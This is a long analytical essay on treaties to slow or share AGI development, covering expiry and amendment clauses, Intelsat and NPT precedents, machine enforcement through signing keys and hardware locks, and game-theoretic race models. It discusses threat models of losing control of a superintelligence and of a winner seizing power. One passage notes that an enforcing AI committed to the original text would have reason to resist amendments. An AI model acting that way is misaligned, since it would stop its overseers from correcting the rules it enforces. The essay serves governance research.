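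Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's chief executive had said his company would not wait for one. The allegation is unproven, but the case shows how hard it is to distinguish a safety pact from collusion when competitors negotiate it themselves.

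*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu fears a future in which a few technology companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI. He wants everyone to have open, cheap access to frontier AI, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. An agreement that restricted the best models to a few American companies would look to Liu like the outcome he fears, whatever its negotiators intended.

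Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that commercial pressure could push AI companies into a race to the bottom on safety. Joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce that risk, but fear of antitrust action may deter companies from cooperating even when the benefits are clear. Felstead thinks American policy can allow such cooperation without giving up the core principles of competition law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports a November debate over whether existing law can already do this or whether companies need clearer guidance from regulators.

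An agreement can slow the race without reducing the leader's advantage, depending on the form of the limit. Suppose a challenger is a year behind the leader. If both must stop at the same level of capability, the challenger reaches that level a year later and the lead disappears. If both must slow down by the same proportion, the challenger stays behind and the one-year lead takes longer to close. If only one organisation may continue, its lead can keep growing.

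The Intelsat plan is closest to the last of these. It would give one project at least a short-term monopoly on AGI, and MacAskill writes that it "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI", which he offers as a reason for the United States to join. He defends the monopoly on the grounds that it would reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment. That is a reasonable argument about safety, but most of the objection about incumbents still stands. Other countries would receive money and access in return for giving up the chance to compete, and once they had fallen far enough behind, they would have little to bargain with if the payments stopped.

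### The features that decide the comparison

Control of everyday decisions probably matters more than the threshold for amendments. A government that can choose what the AGI works on, who supervises it and which information reaches the other members could make itself dominant without amending the treaty. To entrench less than a winner's rule, a bargain would have to let the other members see what the AGI is doing and stop dangerous uses of it. They would need to keep that ability even after they stopped being useful to the leading member.

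Narrow coverage answers several of the objections. The Intelsat series includes a separate proposal to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to automate AI research, and to encourage helpful ones such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. The draft treaty takes a step in this direction by allowing countries to train models with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project if they have approval and inspectors can verify that the models would not meaningfully automate AI research. Under a narrow rule, companies and countries could still compete over everything else, and citizens could still compare their society with others. Forethought is unsure whether anyone can separate the dangerous capabilities from the helpful ones in practice. If not, a narrow rule would either fail to stop the race or expand until it covered most advanced AI.

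Outsiders also need a way in that does not depend on the members' goodwill. This could be a common safety test open to any developer, or voting shares that adjust under a formula that is hard to exploit by racing to increase population. Without something like this, the bargain spreads power among the founders but leaves most people in about the same position as a winner's rule would.

A bargain with these features would very probably entrench less than a winner's rule. The Intelsat design has some of them. Its founders would be much safer than under a lone American project if the kill switches worked and the treaty added the missing requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree. But if the United States could run the AGI alone and ignore the switches, the other eight founders would have agreed in advance to a winner's rule by the United States.

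## Can an agreement stay open to amendment once machines enforce it?

A treaty can provide for its own replacement, as MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI does, and still stay in force unchanged for decades. Whether it does depends largely on what happens if the parties fail to agree on a new one.

Negotiators have five main devices for keeping an agreement open to change. A supermajority rule lets a large enough share of the parties amend the text. Scheduled review has the parties meet at fixed intervals to discuss how the agreement is working. A withdrawal clause lets a party leave, usually after giving notice. An interim agreement commits the parties to negotiate a replacement by a set date. A reauthorization clause ends a rule unless the parties renew it.

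| Device | Result of deadlock | Who gains from deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority amendment | The old rule stays | Whoever the old rule favours |
| Scheduled review | The old rule stays | Whoever the old rule favours |
| Withdrawal | The rule binds everyone except those who leave | Parties that can manage alone |
| Interim agreement | Depends on the text, but the interim terms may simply continue | Often whoever the interim terms favour |
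| Reauthorization clause | The rule ends | Whoever does best without it |

### Should rules expire?

MacAskill argues in *How to make the future better* that major new laws and institutions should come with reauthorization clauses, because AGI could enforce commitments indefinitely. He thinks explicitly temporary commitments are most attractive where nobody is yet wise enough to decide well. His examples are the rights of AI systems, the use of resources in space, and possibly the governance of an AGI project.

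The term could be 20 years, or it could be measured in "subjective" time and end after computers had done a set amount of computation. Suppose a law expires once the world's computers have done a hundred times this year's total. If computing stayed level, the law would last a century. If computing doubled every year, it would last less than seven years, so people would reconsider the law sooner when more was happening. But a country with enormous data centres could run them at full capacity to end a rule it disliked.

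MacAskill cites a similar proposal that Thomas Jefferson made in 1789. The *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not burden the next. A society's decision therefore binds it only until most of the adults alive at the time have died. Using a French mortality table, Jefferson calculated that in a society with 23,994 births a year, 348,417 people would be over 21 at any moment, and half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He called enforcing a constitution or law for longer "an act of force and not of right".

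The same calculation would give more than thirty years in a rich country today. If people stopped ageing, it would give almost no limit, even though founders who never die are one of the main reasons to fear lock-in. Anyone who wants expiry clauses in AI agreements needs a different argument for how long the term should be.

Jefferson's other argument for expiry dates, which doesn't depend on mortality, is that the living can't always repeal a law they dislike. Unequal representation, factions that capture councils, and bribery often keep a majority from getting its way. An expiry date shifts the burden of overcoming these obstacles to the people who want to keep the law.

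Madison replied in February 1790 in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, warning that a government that needed renewal on a fixed date might lapse and leave the country with none, and that frequent revision would breed factions. He also argued that some obligations, such as debts incurred to repel a conquest, benefit people not yet born. If ordinary laws expired, most property rights would expire with them. Madison expected violent struggles between those who wanted the old rights back and those who wanted new ones, and he thought property would lose value as the expiry date approached.

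He also used Jefferson's best argument against him, pointing out that the obstacles to repealing a bad law would also block the renewal of a good one. In the earlier example, nine governments that all had to consent would repair a flawed rule only 13% of the time. A good rule that expired unless all nine renewed it would survive just as rarely.

Madison preferred to assume that people consent to a law unless they object. This assumption is weaker when machines enforce the law. When most people obey a law they could break, that is some evidence that they accept it, but their obedience is very little evidence once they physically can't break it.

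### How Intelsat's temporary terms gave way

MacAskill's main example of a temporary bargain is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that inspired his AGI proposal. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964. The United States received 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on new members' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. COMSAT, a private company that the US government set up, managed the system.

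The United States got favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later. Talks opened in February 1969, the year Intelsat's satellites first reached every continent. Japan and Australia offered a compromise, and delegates agreed on a text in May 1971. The definitive agreements took effect in February 1973, after two-thirds of the members had signed.

The new terms capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. They transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. They also created a procedure for approving separate regional systems, which the interim terms had prohibited.

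The other members gained most from the change, since it gave them more influence and a way to build their own satellites. But the United States had expected to lose its dominant position, and by 1973 it already had much of what it wanted. It had beaten the Soviet Union to a global network, and the rival Soviet network, launched in 1971, stayed small.

This is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes honour a promise to renegotiate. But the United States still needed its partners when the time came to give up power, because Intelsat couldn't work without ground stations abroad and the United States wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. Forethought points out that the United States depends on its allies even more for AGI than it did for satellites. That dependence could shrink quickly, though, once AGI can design chips and run factories.

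Timing is therefore a weak point in the AGI version. Forethought's draft treaty could leave the interim terms in place for up to five years after AGI. If AI made research ten times faster, those five years would bring fifty years of progress at the old pace. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived, so a dispute over the definition could delay the talks. The draft also sets no consequence for missing the deadline. The smaller members would be safer if the talks took place before AGI, while the leading country still needed their chips.

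### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 also began with a limited term but later became permanent. Under it, most countries agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers it recognises agree to pursue disarmament.

The superpowers wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to be permanent from the start. Onderco explains in *Networked Nonproliferation* that neither the American draft of 1965 nor the Soviet draft of 1967 had an end date, and that America's European allies objected. West Germany worried that its industry would fall behind, and Switzerland thought a permanent commitment was hardly conceivable in a field changing so unpredictably. Italy's delegate compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that might burst. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, with a right to leave on six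 months' notice. The Soviet Union rejected such an easy exit, and the negotiators settled on 25 years.

When the term ended, a majority of the parties would decide whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it "for an additional fixed period or periods". The text didn't include an option to let the treaty lapse.

By 1995 the countries that had demanded the limit no longer needed it, because the United States had given its allies military help and the protection of its own nuclear weapons. Opposition to permanence now came mainly from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries that thought the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. Critics proposed several alternatives, including a "green-light" rolling extension, in which each new period would need a positive vote, and a "red-light" extension, in which each period would begin unless a majority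 voted to stop it.

The critics feared that permanence would let the nuclear states keep their arsenals "in perpetuity", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*. Indonesia and South Africa proposed linking the extension to a stronger review process and a set of disarmament principles, while Canada collected signatures for indefinite extension. By the third week of the conference it had at least 90, more than half of the parties, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The delegates couldn't agree on how to vote, so the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala, asked them to accept only that a majority existed. On 11 May they adopted the extension without a vote, together with the promises on review and disarmament. Under the decision, the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely" (United Nations, 1995).

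Some countries still argue that the extension was conditional on the promises, but they have had little success enforcing any such condition. The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, as the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* reports. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* describes how a single dispute prevented agreement each time. The United States blocked agreement in 2015, Russia blocked it in 2022, and in 2026 the United States and Iran could not agree on language about Iran.

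The expiry date gave countries without nuclear weapons leverage, but they could use it only once. There was a good argument for making the treaty permanent, because a treaty that might lapse gives every member a reason to keep a weapons programme within reach. A rolling extension, especially a red-light one, would have reduced that danger while preserving some leverage.

If an agreement lets its parties make it permanent whenever it comes up for renewal, they are likely to do so eventually. If the parties to a 20-year agreement have a 20% chance of choosing permanence at each renewal, there is about a 67% chance that they will have chosen it by the fifth. An AI agreement could avoid this by allowing extensions only for a fixed number of years.

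### What studies of constitutions and treaties find

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) examines how long constitutions last and why. According to the University of Illinois's Cline Center, it found that only half last more than nineteen years, which is also Jefferson's figure. The publisher's summary gives nine years. Early in the project, when it covered some 760 constitutions, Ginsburg told the Illinois News Bureau that their average age was only 16 years and that many ended soon after they were adopted. All three figures suggest that a written constitution is much less permanent than it looks.

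Elkins and colleagues found that crises endanger constitutions and that good design can lower the risk substantially. They count flexibility among the helpful features, whether it comes from formal amendment or from judges who reinterpret the text. Flexibility lets new groups into the bargain, which gives those groups a reason to defend it. In a later paper, described in The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton attribute the 200-year survival of Norway's constitution mainly to how easy it is to change. By then, only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted had lasted even 100 years.

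Norway shows why how long a constitution lasts is a poor measure of entrenchment. A constitution can last for centuries without locking much in if people keep amending it, and a rigid one can do a lot of damage before a crisis ends it. One country can't prove the point, though, and peaceful countries may find it easier both to amend a constitution and to keep it.

In the past, people have escaped rules that no longer worked through revolution or neglect. If machines kept enforcing a rigid specification through a crisis, people would have to rely on amendment instead.

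Most treaties expire on a set date or let parties withdraw or suspend their obligations. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, signed between 1925 and 2004. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), she reports that the typical agreement has a fixed term, as do just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80% of economic ones. Her chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* adds that 70% of the agreements allow withdrawal and 19% have an escape clause, which lets a party suspend its obligations in certain circumstances. Only 13 of the 234, about 6%, have no escape clause, no withdrawal clause and no end date, so an AI agreement without any of these would be very unusual.

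Koremenos thinks states limit an agreement's duration mainly when they can't predict who will gain from it. Her example in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, whose export quotas also determined voting power. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African countries with fast-growing harvests wanted quotas that could change. A limited term made the deal acceptable to both groups. They renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. So an agreement that favours the leaders at first doesn't have to protect them permanently.

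*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) also found that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those with one. This may be because countries choose fixed terms for easier subjects, but the result fits Intelsat's history, and speed would matter a great deal in an AI race.

None of this shows that an AI agreement could safely expire. Exporters would lose money if a coffee agreement lapsed, but they could sign another the following year. With a lapsed limit on AI development, one side might gain a decisive lead before the negotiators met again.

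### A draft treaty with no end date

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty that would be permanent for this reason. They think superintelligence built with anything like current methods could kill everyone. Their treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, require approval for those above 10²², and restrict research that makes AI more capable.

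The treaty has "unlimited duration". Scher and colleagues intend it to last until the danger has passed, which might require years of success in solving alignment problems and expert consensus that the methods work. But no clause ends it automatically when those conditions are met.

The power to amend the agreement belongs to an Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Both must agree to any amendment. Other countries may recommend changes, but the council doesn't have to adopt them. The council must hold a review conference every three years, and all parties may attend.

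If the United States and China each had an independent 80% chance of supporting a sensible amendment, they would pass it 64% of the time. With five council members, the figure would fall to 33%. Scher and colleagues keep the council small partly for this reason. But a small council disadvantages other countries, because either government alone could keep an arrangement it liked after most of the world wanted it to end.

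Technical details are easier to change. A separate technical body can revise definitions and methods, but either council member can veto the changes. In an emergency, the body's director can change the computing limits immediately, but the change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. So the treaty is permanent, but the power that is easiest to abuse requires quick reauthorization.

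The limits would probably need frequent revision even if the parties' aims never changed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If progress continued at that rate despite the research ban, then by the first review conference a training run at the legal limit could produce a system that would have taken 27 times as much computation when the agreement began. After ten years, the factor would be about 59,000. A specification that nobody can amend may therefore become too weak as easily as too strict.

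A country could legally withdraw, but the consequences would be severe. It could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, a formula that older arms treaties also use. During those months it would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment, or make them permanently inoperable. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the other parties could respond with sabotage or military strikes.

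These terms would stop a country from leaving in order to race, but they also remove a traditional way to force a renegotiation, because a government that threatened to leave would be threatening to disarm itself. Scher and colleagues point out that treaties of unlimited duration can still collapse. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, but the United States withdrew in 2019, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer comply.

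### What machine enforcement adds

Under most of these arrangements, people carry out an amendment. The parties adopt a new text, and inspectors and courts start applying it. Machine enforcement adds several technical steps, and if one of them failed, a legally valid amendment could have no effect.

The enforcement system must first verify that the new specification is genuine. The usual method would be a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Each member could hold one key, and the system would accept a new specification only if enough members had signed it.

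Requiring fewer signatures to amend the agreement reduces the risk that lost keys will make amendment impossible, but it makes theft more dangerous. Suppose there are nine members, and each has an independent 5% chance of losing its key over the life of the agreement. If an amendment needs all nine signatures, there is a 37% chance that the members will permanently lose the ability to amend. If it needs six, the chance is only about 0.06%. If a thief also had an independent 5% chance of stealing each key, the chance of getting at least six would be about one in a million. A shared flaw in the devices that store the keys would make both estimates for the six-signature rule far too low.

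Keys also have to pass to the right people. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, diplomats could negotiate over which new state would take on its treaty obligations. A digital lock on those treaties would still have opened only for whoever held the old Soviet key. The members of an agreement would need a way to replace a key after a coup or a civil war, and whoever could replace keys would in effect control who could amend the agreement.

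When the system accepts a new specification, existing certificates remain valid if the new rule permits everything the old one did, because any AI system that met the old rule also meets the new one. If the new rule forbids anything more, every AI system needs a new certificate. Recertifying 10,000 systems at 100 a day would take 100 days, more than three times as long as an emergency change could last under Scher and colleagues' treaty. Members would have to decide whether uncertified systems could keep running in the meantime.

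Machine enforcement therefore makes it easier to loosen a rule than to tighten one. A safety agreement should make tightening easier, because its most urgent amendments will often close newly discovered loopholes. Better automated proof-writing and spare capacity for verification would help.

If an AI system that interprets the agreement has the goal of upholding the original text, it has a reason to resist amendments, much as it would resist any other attempt to weaken the rules. Its goal should be to uphold whatever text the authorised body most recently adopted. But then anyone who took control of that body could use the system for their own ends. The members could limit the damage by delaying each amendment for a few months and letting a separate body block changes to the amendment procedure, though both safeguards would also slow down good amendments.

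Officials and courts can bend a rule in an emergency, but an automated system would need an explicit escape clause specifying who could suspend the rule and for how long. The members should also test the entire amendment process with a harmless change soon after the agreement takes effect, and repeat the test regularly. Otherwise they might not discover that the process doesn't work until they urgently need it.

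### When a lapse would restart the race

Suppose two powers, A and B, agree to cap AI training for ten years, after which the cap expires unless both renew it. Continuing the deal after that would be worth 100 units in total. A race would destroy 20 of those units through accidents and conflict, and the winner would take the rest. At first each side has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 40 to each on average. If they share the gains from cooperation equally, each gets 50.

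During the ten years, A builds power stations, trains engineers and stockpiles parts that the agreement doesn't cover. By the expiry date, it has a 75% chance of winning a race. Racing is now worth 60 to A and 20 to B, so A will refuse any deal that gives it less than 60. If the two again split the gains from cooperation equally, A gets 70 and B gets 30. A has broken no rule, but it can negotiate much better terms because it is better prepared for the agreement to end.

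B would probably expect this and prepare as well. If each side spent 15 units on preparation, their chances would be even again and they would renew at 50 each, but subtracting that 15 would leave each with only 35. Each could have expected 40 from racing at the start, so unless ten years of delay were worth more than 5 units to each side, the expiry clause would have made the agreement worse than no agreement.

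The result depends on what happens when the parties fail to renew. Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that let chips keep working only while several parties continue to approve. If the agreement lapsed, such locks could stop the chips on both sides. If A's economy depended more on AI than B's, a shutdown might leave A with 20 units and B with 40.

| What happens without renewal | A's value without a deal | B's value without a deal | Terms of renewal (A–B) |
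|---|---|---|---|
| The race resumes | 60 | 20 | 70–30 |
| The chips stop on both sides | 20 | 40 | 40–60 |
| The old terms continue | 50 | 50 | 50–50 |

A shutdown removes A's reward for preparing to race, but it gives the advantage to whichever side can better manage without AI. If the old terms continue, neither side can use the deadline to extract concessions, but the agreement is effectively permanent because neither can force a change.

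The best compromise is probably to set different expiry rules for different parts of an agreement. The terms that divide votes, profits and access to AI resemble coffee quotas, since the parties can't know what division will seem fair in ten years and could survive a temporary lapse. Those terms could expire often. A narrow ban on the most dangerous training could stay in force until the parties agreed to change it, because a lapse might do irreversible harm and the ban would leave most other choices open.

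Hardware locks can support such an arrangement only while each side needs the other's approval to run its chips. If a country secretly found a way around the locks, it would be back in the situation described in the first row of the table, and its rival might not know until the talks had failed.

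## Can such a bargain be reached and kept during a race?

Expiry rules and hardware locks matter only if the rivals sign an agreement. The chance that a bargain holds, which is s in the formula that compares the two risks, depends on whether the rivals would rather stop than race and whether each expects the other to keep its word. The seriousness of this commitment problem depends on what each side could gain by cheating.

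### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Two states choosing between holding back and racing may face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back if the other does too, and races only if it fears the other will race.

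Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from the premises of people who want the United States to race: the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and care above all about survival. If so, a racing state faces three dangers. First, a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to attack the data centres first. Second, the AI would be strong enough to defeat any army, so losing control of it would be disastrous, and the sudden jump in capability would leave little time to learn how to control it. Third, the people running the project would gain power over their fellow citizens as well as foreigners, so a democracy that won the race might not remain one.

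The paper illustrates the result with a table of payoffs. The printed table gives the lone racer 0 and its restrained rival 2, but the argument requires the reverse, so the version below swaps them.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10 each | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If A thinks there is a probability p that B will hold back, then holding back is worth 10p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A should hold back if p is above one in nine, about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. If joint restraint were worth only 3 to each side instead of 10, A would need to be at least 50% confident that B would hold back. If a lone racer could expect 12 instead of 2, A would do better by racing however confident it was, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

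In their other example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance China will build one, which it considers just as bad. It should therefore race. A treaty that cut the 20% to below 10% would reverse the choice, even if some risk of cheating remained.

This argument has two weaknesses. Concentrated power endangers citizens, but a president who would control the project might see it as a benefit, and a ruling party with no domestic rivals might not care. The argument also assumes that inspectors can tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Coe and Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal military secrets. Agreements are easier when a weapon looks unlike civilian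 technology and the economy doesn't depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition, but a superintelligence project might meet both because it would need enormous, visible data centres. This distinction looks weaker in late 2026 because the companies closest to automating AI research also sell AI to the public, and satellites can find a data centre but can't show what it is computing.

### When would self-interest favour a pause?

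*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how bad a disaster must look before a selfish state would rather pause than race. Two states each choose whether to race or pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control, which is ruinous for both sides. A state that pauses removes this risk from its own project but falls behind. The 15% is a judgement based partly on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to disasters of this size.

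Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. A catastrophe is worth −C to both. If both states make the same choice, the one that is ahead by Δ wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where σ measures how uncertain the race is. When σ is small, a slight lead almost decides the result. Racing against a rival that has paused multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). With σ at 0.1, this is about 4.5, so if two equal rivals made different choices, the racer would win 82% of the time.

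Comparing the expected payoffs gives two thresholds. Let R be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × R − 1

If the rival races, the state should pause anyway only when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × R − 1

For two equal rivals, the formulas give these values:

| Conditions | Smallest C for pausing if the rival pauses | Smallest C for pausing even if the rival races |
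|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize (W = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, and both pause if C is above 8.9, which they call Safe Harmony. Between those values the states are in a trust dilemma, called Trust, where a joint pause and a race are both stable. A fourth situation, Subversion, appears when one side has a large lead. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

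A C of 1.6 is demanding, because the government must think the gap between defeat and catastrophe is 1.6 times as large as the gap between victory and defeat. The cautious state in Katzke and Futerman's example considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so its C is zero and it would race in this model. The two papers disagree mainly because they assume different things about restraint. Katzke and Futerman assume that nobody builds superintelligence and nobody ends up dominated, whereas Roussel and colleagues assume that a joint pause makes development safe but one side still wins. Such a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe but not the risk of a single winner, which is the risk that the argument for binding is meant to address.

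A bargain that also shares the prize would be easier to keep. Suppose a state considers catastrophe no worse than defeat, and values defeat at 0 and complete victory at 1. If it races while an equal rival pauses, it has an 82% chance of winning and then an 85% chance of keeping control, so racing is worth about 0.7. An ordinary joint pause gives it an even chance of winning everything, which is worth 0.5. If a deal guaranteed each side something it valued at more than 0.7, neither would gain by defecting.

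The model sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it at 0.15, though the two need not be equal. If racing gave twice the speed advantage for the same danger, the threshold for a joint pause would rise only from 1.6 to 2.2, but the threshold for pausing alone would rise from 8.9 to about 53. A joint pause could still be stable, but it would depend much more on trust. The model also assumes that each state chooses only once and that the race ends when somebody wins.

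Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that year. Both are evidence that researchers and officials are concerned, but they are weak evidence of how a president or party leader would weigh catastrophe against defeat.

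### Why a lasting deal is harder to sign

Rivals that both want a deal still have to agree on its terms. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models cooperation in two stages. States first bargain over which agreement to adopt, and then have to enforce it even though each could gain for a while by cheating.

In the second stage, a state will keep to the agreement if

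r × D ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)]

Here r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, D is how long it could cheat before the other side responded, a is its yearly gain from cheating, c is its yearly loss if cooperation collapses, and z is its yearly benefit from the agreement. Suppose r is 10%, c is 1 and z is 0.5. If cheating brings in 2 a year, the agreement survives even if the other side takes almost seven years to respond. If it brings in 10, the other side has to respond within about 18 months, and if it brings in 100, within about eight weeks. Cheating on an AI agreement could be extremely profitable, so inspectors would have to detect it very quickly.

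Inspectors might also have to be quicker than the formula suggests, because it assumes that the victim can retaliate. Fearon notes that this assumption fails when a single act of cheating permanently weakens the other side, as when one faction in a civil war seizes the state. A decisive strategic advantage would have the same effect, so inspectors would have to catch cheating before the cheater's lead became decisive, however much both sides valued the future.

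A state that cares a lot about the future is easier to trust once it has signed a deal, but it may take longer to agree to one. In Fearon's model, each side prefers a different one of two possible deals and waits for the other to give in. The more a state cares about the future, the more it has to gain from holding out for better terms. In one of the paper's examples, for each year without a deal, each side loses five times the difference in value between the two deals. The average wait in the slowest case is one year at a discount rate of 10%, two years at 5%, and ten years at 1%.

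A treaty that machines would enforce forever would therefore be unusually trustworthy but also unusually hard to agree on. Expiry dates can make agreement easier because they give each side less reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose better terms would bring a state one extra unit of benefit a year, and the state discounts future benefits at 5% a year. That extra benefit is worth 20 units today if the deal is permanent, 12.6 if it lasts 20 years, and 4.4 if it lasts five.

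Strictly speaking, Fearon's result about shorter horizons applies when the gains from cooperation themselves end. An AI agreement would instead come up for renewal, and if everyone expected the first division of votes and profits to become the starting point for the next, much of the original stake would return. Both sides might also plan to cheat just before the agreement ended. Fearon sets this problem aside partly because states usually don't know exactly when cooperation will end, but with an expiry clause they would know the date.

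A limited term also protects states if their gains from an agreement change, as it did in the coffee agreements. But rivals may disagree about how easy leaving should be. According to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, a state that expects to grow stronger gives up more when it accepts terms that make leaving difficult. A country that expected to pull ahead in AI would therefore want an easy exit, while its rival would want to make leaving nearly impossible.

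Having more parties can speed up talks, because a state that holds out risks being left behind when the others sign without it. France and Germany used this threat against Britain while negotiating the Single European Act in the 1980s. The same threat would put little pressure on the United States or China, since an agreement to stop the race needs both.

### Is a sure share better than a gamble?

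MacAskill argues in *How to make the future better* that a leading country should want to share, because superintelligence could make the world so rich that a guaranteed 80% of everything would be much better than an 80% chance of everything and a 20% chance of nothing.

The argument works only if each extra unit of wealth matters less than the one before, as does the case for an even split between the United States and China in Forethought's example. Suppose a state values wealth by its square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good. It would then value an 80% chance of everything the same as a certain 64%. A rival with the other 20% chance would accept anything above 4%. Any split that gives the leader between 64% and 96% therefore leaves both better off than racing does, even before counting the risk of war or losing control.

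The argument also fails if both sides are overconfident. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 64%. Those demands add up to at least 128%, so no split can satisfy both. Some prizes are hard to divide. A government may care less about wealth than about being the strongest power or preserving its political system. Even when both sides would accept a wide range of splits, Fearon's model suggests that they may spend years fighting over which one to choose.

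The hardest problem is that, after the race, a winner with a loyal machine army could take back the other side's share. If the rival in the example has been promised 20%, it should accept only if it thinks there is at least a 45% chance that the winner will keep the promise. A rival that valued every unit equally would need to be certain. MacAskill accepts that the United States would have to make its commitments credible, and suggests tracking computing power and researchers to check compliance. These checks could show whether either side was cheating during development, but they wouldn't make a superintelligent winner keep its promise afterwards. The weaker side would need something that the winner couldn't take back, such as real control over part of the computing power or a veto that the AI enforced.

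MacAskill also sees hope in the leaders' own interests. Those in both Washington and Beijing might prefer to go slower, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten whoever was in charge. Each side would probably also discover through spying if the other had sped up, so they could cooperate step by step, each continuing as long as the other did. The United States might start by limiting how many power stations it builds each year and invite China to do the same.

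Unlike software, power stations suit this strategy because they take years to build and are easy to see. MacAskill concedes that during a fast intelligence explosion, a state might break its word and try to leap ahead before its rival found out. Rivals would therefore do better to start with limits on slow, visible projects such as power stations, well before AI can do most AI research.

### Would China cheat?

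In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, United States, 2026), Dodge and Hochberg expect any such agreement to be one-sided. American courts would enforce it against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies could ignore it. The paper compares this to Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. China is also behind in leading models and chips, so it would gain from rules that slowed everyone else.

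Dodge and Hochberg also think verification is close to impossible. The same model can draft a legal document and a phishing campaign, and an inspector counting equipment could not tell the two uses apart. Instead, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and expertise, and they cite estimates that control of these inputs could last another five to ten years.

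The two halves of this proposal are in tension. Export controls work only if somebody can track advanced chips, and a limit on training could use the same tracking. If smuggling makes tracking hopeless, as the paper's own examples of leaks suggest it might, export controls will fail too. Germany's neighbours also knew about its violations but lacked the will to respond, and automatic enforcement is meant to remove the need to decide whether to act. Still, because of the legal asymmetry, an agreement that relied on each government to police its own companies would bind the United States more tightly than China.

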